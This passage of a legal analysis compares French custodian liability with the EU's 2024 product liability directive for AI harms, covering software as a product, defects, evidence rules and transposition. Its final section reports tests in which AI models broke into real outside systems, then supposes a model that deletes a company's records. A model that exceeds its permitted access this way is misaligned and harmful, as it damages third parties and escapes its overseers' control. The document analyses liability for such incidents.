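The warehouse company may recover little from the developer under the contract. If the contract validly caps the developer's liability at €50,000, the company bears the other €150,000 even if the update caused the accident. The visitor is not a party to the contract, so the cap would not reduce a claim the visitor brought directly against the developer as custodian of the structure.

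The theories also differ in who bears the risk of insolvency. If the update caused the harm and the developer is bankrupt, split custody could leave the visitor with nothing, even if the evidence is clear. Under joint custody, the visitor could still collect €200,000 from the warehouse company, which could not then recover the developer's half.

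## What does custodian liability add to the EU's new product liability rules?

Custodian liability is most useful to victims who have no claim under the EU's new product liability directive, *Directive (UE) 2024/2853 du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2024), which makes manufacturers liable without fault for harm from defective products, including software. A victim who sues a developer as custodian must persuade a court that software is a thing and that the developer kept custody of it, neither of which the directive requires. The directive applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which France transposed in 1998 and which is now in Articles 1245 to 1245-17 of the Civil Code.

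### Software as a product

The directive treats software as a product however customers obtain it, so it covers a model running on the developer's servers as well as an app on a phone. A developer of AI systems counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. If a company builds an exempt model into a product it sells, the company, rather than the people who released the model, is liable for the model's defects.

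The EU's product liability rules do not treat information as a product, so they may not cover harmful advice from a chatbot. In Krone (2021), the EU Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine has likewise only given bad advice. The better view is that the program itself is defective, but the directive does not settle the point.

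The main defendant is the manufacturer. A company that puts its own name on someone else's system also counts as a manufacturer. If a component was defective, the victim can sue both its maker and the maker of the finished product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, the victim can sue the company that stored and shipped the product. A distributor is liable only when none of these can be found in the EU, and it can avoid liability by naming one of them, or its own supplier, within a month. These rules help victims less when a developer outside the EU sells access directly over the internet, because there may be no importer or distributor.

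### Defects and the manufacturer's control

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may legitimately expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7, judges must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour. This largely answers Meunier's question of whether drift in a learning system can be a defect. A developer also cannot escape liability by listing every imaginable error in its terms of use. However, releasing a safer model does not by itself prove that the previous one was defective.

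Under the 1985 directive, manufacturers could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after they released the product. The new directive keeps this defence except where the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has this control if it supplies or authorises the component or the change, or if it can supply updates. In the warehouse accident, the developer could not argue that the robot arm was safe on delivery if its own update had made the arm dangerous.

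"Manufacturer's control" resembles custody of the structure in that both keep the maker liable after someone else has taken possession of the product. But control is easier to establish. In the liquid oxygen case, the Cour de cassation looked for power over all the elements of the cylinder, whereas under the directive the ability to send updates is enough. Vermeys's objection that nobody masters a learning system therefore has little force against the directive's test.

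However, control only extends the period during which the manufacturer is liable for defects, so the victim still has no claim unless the product was defective. A developer's control is also limited if it lets people download its model, because it cannot make them install a security fix. The preamble excludes liability for a missing update if the product's owner failed to install the one supplied.

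### Evidence, defences and losses

The victim must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier. If the claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and can require it in an understandable form. A developer might have to hand over its logs and test results and explain them. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

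The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle, much like the cider bottle in the 1981 case. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of that defect.

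Another presumption suits AI especially well. If a defect or causal link remains excessively difficult to prove despite disclosure, for example because the case is technically complex, the victim need only show that it is probable. The victim does not have to explain how the AI system works to establish this difficulty.

Under split custody, the patient whose wrong dose had several causes could lose against both the developer and the hospital. The directive would help this patient because a third party's contribution does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The patient could recover full compensation from the developer by showing that the model was probably defective and probably contributed to the error.

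For the same reason, a manufacturer remains liable when a hacker exploits a security flaw that made the product defective, whereas a custodian might plead force majeure. But manufacturers, unlike custodians, escape liability if the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under their control could not have revealed the defect. AI developers may use this defence for failures that nobody yet knows how to detect. The directive lets member states exclude the defence for some products, but France has so far done so only for parts and products of the human body.

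The largest gap in the EU rules is in the losses they cover. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The rules exclude property used only for work and data with any professional use. A freelancer who also keeps family photos on a work laptop could claim for damage to the laptop but not for the loss of a client file.

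Under the directive, pure financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy do not give rise to a claim on their own. The trade publication ActuIA notes in *Agents IA* (2026) that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive would not change this, because it makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money.

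| | Product liability directive | Custodian liability |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant | The manufacturer, and in some cases the importer, representative, logistics company, distributor or online platform | Whoever had use, direction and control of the thing, presumed to be its owner |
| Need for a defect | Always, although the court may presume it | None, but the victim must prove something abnormal if the thing was at rest or touched nobody |
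| Recoverable loss | Death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of private data | Any loss that French law recognises, including a company's |
| Proof | Damage, defect and causation, with disclosure and presumptions | Damage, the act of the thing and custody, with presumptions for moving things and owners |
| Defences | Mainly that the defect arose later and outside the manufacturer's control, was undiscoverable, or resulted from legal requirements; the victim's fault can reduce the award | Force majeure; the victim's fault can reduce the award |
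| Time limits | Three years from when the victim knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the defendant; in any case ten years from marketing, or 25 for slow-developing injuries | Usually five years from when the victim knew or should have known the facts; for bodily injury, ten years from when the injury stabilised |

The ten-year limit could matter for long-lived robots. If a robot marketed in 2027 injures someone in 2038, the claim against its manufacturer has expired, but the victim can still sue the custodian. A substantial modification restarts the ten years, and according to the directive's preamble, an update or an AI system's continued learning can count as one.

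### Can a victim still sue the developer as custodian?

Article 3 of the directive forbids member states to keep stricter or more lenient rules within its field, but Article 2 preserves national claims that rest on grounds other than a product's defectiveness. The preamble gives fault and the warranty against hidden defects as examples of such grounds, but does not mention custody.

The Court of Justice interpreted similar wording in González Sánchez (2002). A Spanish patient who said a blood transfusion had infected her with hepatitis C relied on a 1984 consumer law that was more favourable to her than the statute transposing the 1985 directive. The Court held that the directive allowed other general liability rules only if they had a different basis, such as fault or hidden defects. The directive also protected special liability schemes that already existed, but the Court limited this to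 schemes for a particular sector, which would not include a rule as general as Article 1242.

On 11 July 2018, the Cour de cassation held that a claim against a producer as custodian of the structure, once the product is in circulation, necessarily rests on a safety defect. It thus rejected the argument that a custody claim against a producer has a different basis from liability under the directive because Article 1242 requires the act of a thing, not a defect. A person injured by a defective robot therefore cannot avoid the directive's time limits or its defence for undiscoverable defects by calling the developer a custodian.

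When a developer provides a model as a cloud service, victims could make the new argument that it has custody because it still has power over the model, rather than because it is responsible for a hidden flaw. But the directive now covers this continuing power, which it calls the manufacturer's control. A court would probably find that the custody claim and the claim under the directive have the same basis, at least for injuries and other losses within the directive's scope.

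EU law leaves more room for national liability rules on business losses. In Moteurs Leroy Somer (2009), which concerned a generator fire at a hospital in Lyon, the Court of Justice held that the 1985 directive did not prevent national law from imposing liability without fault for damage to property in professional use. Article 6 of the new directive likewise does not affect compensation under other liability regimes.

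French law may leave less room for custodian liability here. The Cour de cassation held in 2015 that the French product liability articles also cover professional property, since Parliament had not limited them to private goods. If France keeps this wider scope when it transposes the new directive, a company could claim for damaged machinery under the product rules, and the 2018 reasoning would probably exclude a claim based on custodian liability. If Parliament adopts the directive's narrower list of recoverable damage, custodian liability becomes more useful against developers.

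### Claims against the deployer

A claim against the deployer usually avoids the conflict, because most deployers are not manufacturers. In Dutrueux (2011), the leading case, a heated mattress burned a patient during an operation at a public hospital. French administrative law made the hospital liable without fault for its defective equipment. Because the hospital had only used the mattress, the Court of Justice held that the directive allowed this liability, provided that the producer could still be sued. The same reasoning should protect a custody claim against a warehouse or hospital that uses an AI system.

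Custodian liability adds most for injured people when the product has no defect. A sound, well-designed robot arm may still strike a visitor who steps into its path. The manufacturer then owes nothing under the directive, but the custodian must pay, subject to any reduction for the visitor's own fault. Custodian liability also gives the visitor someone else to sue if the manufacturer is insolvent or abroad.

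A deployer that compensates the victim can try to recover the money from the developer. Article 5 allows claims by anyone who has legally taken over the victim's rights, and under French law a person who pays a debt that ultimately falls on someone else can take over those rights. In the warehouse example, the company could argue that the contract's €50,000 cap does not apply when it exercises the visitor's rights, because no contract can limit the manufacturer's liability towards the injured person. The developer would reply that the company agreed to the cap. The directive does not resolve this dispute.

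A deployer that builds an AI system for its own use counts as a manufacturer. A hospital that fine-tunes a model may also count as one if it substantially changes the system outside the developer's control and puts the new version into service. It would then be liable under the directive, unless the defect lay in a part it had not changed, and patients would probably lose the custody claim for the same defect.

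### The EU's plans for operators

The EU considered its own version of custody before settling for product liability. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission proposed liability without fault for the operators of certain digital technologies, such as drones in public spaces. It defined the operator as the person who controls the risk of the operation and benefits from it, which is close to the French idea of custody. If there were two operators, the one with more control over the risk would be liable. The two might be the business that decides to use the system and the company that continuously defines its features and provides technical support.

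The European Parliament adopted much of this plan in its resolution of 20 October 2020. Operators of high-risk AI systems would have been liable without fault, though they could have raised force majeure as a defence, and they would have had to carry insurance. If a system had several operators, each would have been liable for the full sum. The draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain other losses. Operators of other AI systems could have avoided liability by proving that they were not at fault. The draft would have avoided the French debate about tangible things and allowed joint liability between parties with different powers. The Commission never proposed it as legislation.

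The AI liability directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have kept liability based on fault and only made fault claims easier to prove, through disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission announced the proposal's withdrawal in February 2025 and formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025. National law therefore still mostly governs the liability of deployers who are not manufacturers.

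### Transposition in France

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the product liability directive. A year before the deadline, the deputy Sacha Houlié asked the justice minister in *Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853* when Parliament would receive a bill. Houlié also asked whether the government would transpose the directive separately or as part of the stalled reform of civil liability, which would have limited custody to tangible things.

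The ministry chose to amend Articles 1245 to 1245-17 and sent its draft to the Paris bar on 27 January 2026. Kowalski (2026), in *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français*, found the draft broadly faithful to the EU directive but criticised it for not expressly mentioning medically recognised psychological harm, the loss of non-professional data, or the liability of companies whose software becomes a component of another product. The draft preserved claims for fault and hidden defects, but the report does not mention custody.

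It is unconfirmed whether the government has put the draft before Parliament. On 25 November 2026 the economy minister presented a bill adapting French law to EU law on subjects including consumer protection and health, according to the Élysée's *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 25 novembre 2026* (2026). The legal news service actuEL DJ, in *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain*, reports that the bill has 52 articles. The examples it gives, such as foreign investment and the AI Act, do not include product liability, but the list is not exhaustive. Parliament had still not adopted the previous bill of this kind, so it is very unlikely to pass this one by the deadline.

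Late transposition would matter because a victim cannot enforce an untransposed directive against a private company. Judges would have to interpret the Code's existing articles in line with the directive as far as their wording allows. They could easily treat software as a movable good, but would find it harder to refuse a defence that the Code still grants.

### A model that breaks out of a test

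In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described tests in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. These events came before the directive's starting date. Suppose an American developer has a similar accident in 2027, after France has transposed the directive. Its unreleased model enters a French company's network and deletes order records. The company spends €80,000 restoring them and loses €120,000 in sales.

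The developer would argue that it never placed its model on the EU market or put it into service there. Under Article 4, placing a product on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU for the first time, and the developer has supplied the model to nobody. Putting a product into service means using it in the EU for the first time in the course of a business. If the test ran in the United States, harm to a computer in France hardly amounts to use there. The argument is weaker if the test ran in a European data centre, because a developer that makes a product for its own use is still a manufacturer. The developer could reply that testing the model does not yet count as using it.

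The company's claim under the directive would fail in any case, because the company is not a natural person, its records are professional data, and its lost sales are financial losses. If the model had also erased a customer's private photos, the customer could claim the cost of recovering them, but only if the model counted as placed on the market or put into service.

Custodian liability could fill this gap. French law would probably apply under the EU's choice-of-law rules, because the damage occurred in France. The directive would not exclude the claim, because the losses are outside its scope and the 2018 ruling concerned products already in circulation. Custody would also be easier to assign than in most AI cases. If the developer ran the test itself, it owned the model, set its task and could stop it, and no deployer or customer shared those powers. If an outside contractor ran the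 test, the developer would have to show that custody had passed to the contractor.

Breaking into a stranger's network is clearly abnormal behaviour, and the developer's configuration error would not be force majeure. The main obstacle to a custodian liability claim is again that the model and the records are intangible. The company should therefore also sue for fault under Articles 1240 and 1241. Connecting a model to the internet by mistake during a hacking test looks like negligence, and a fault claim does not depend on whether software counts as a thing.
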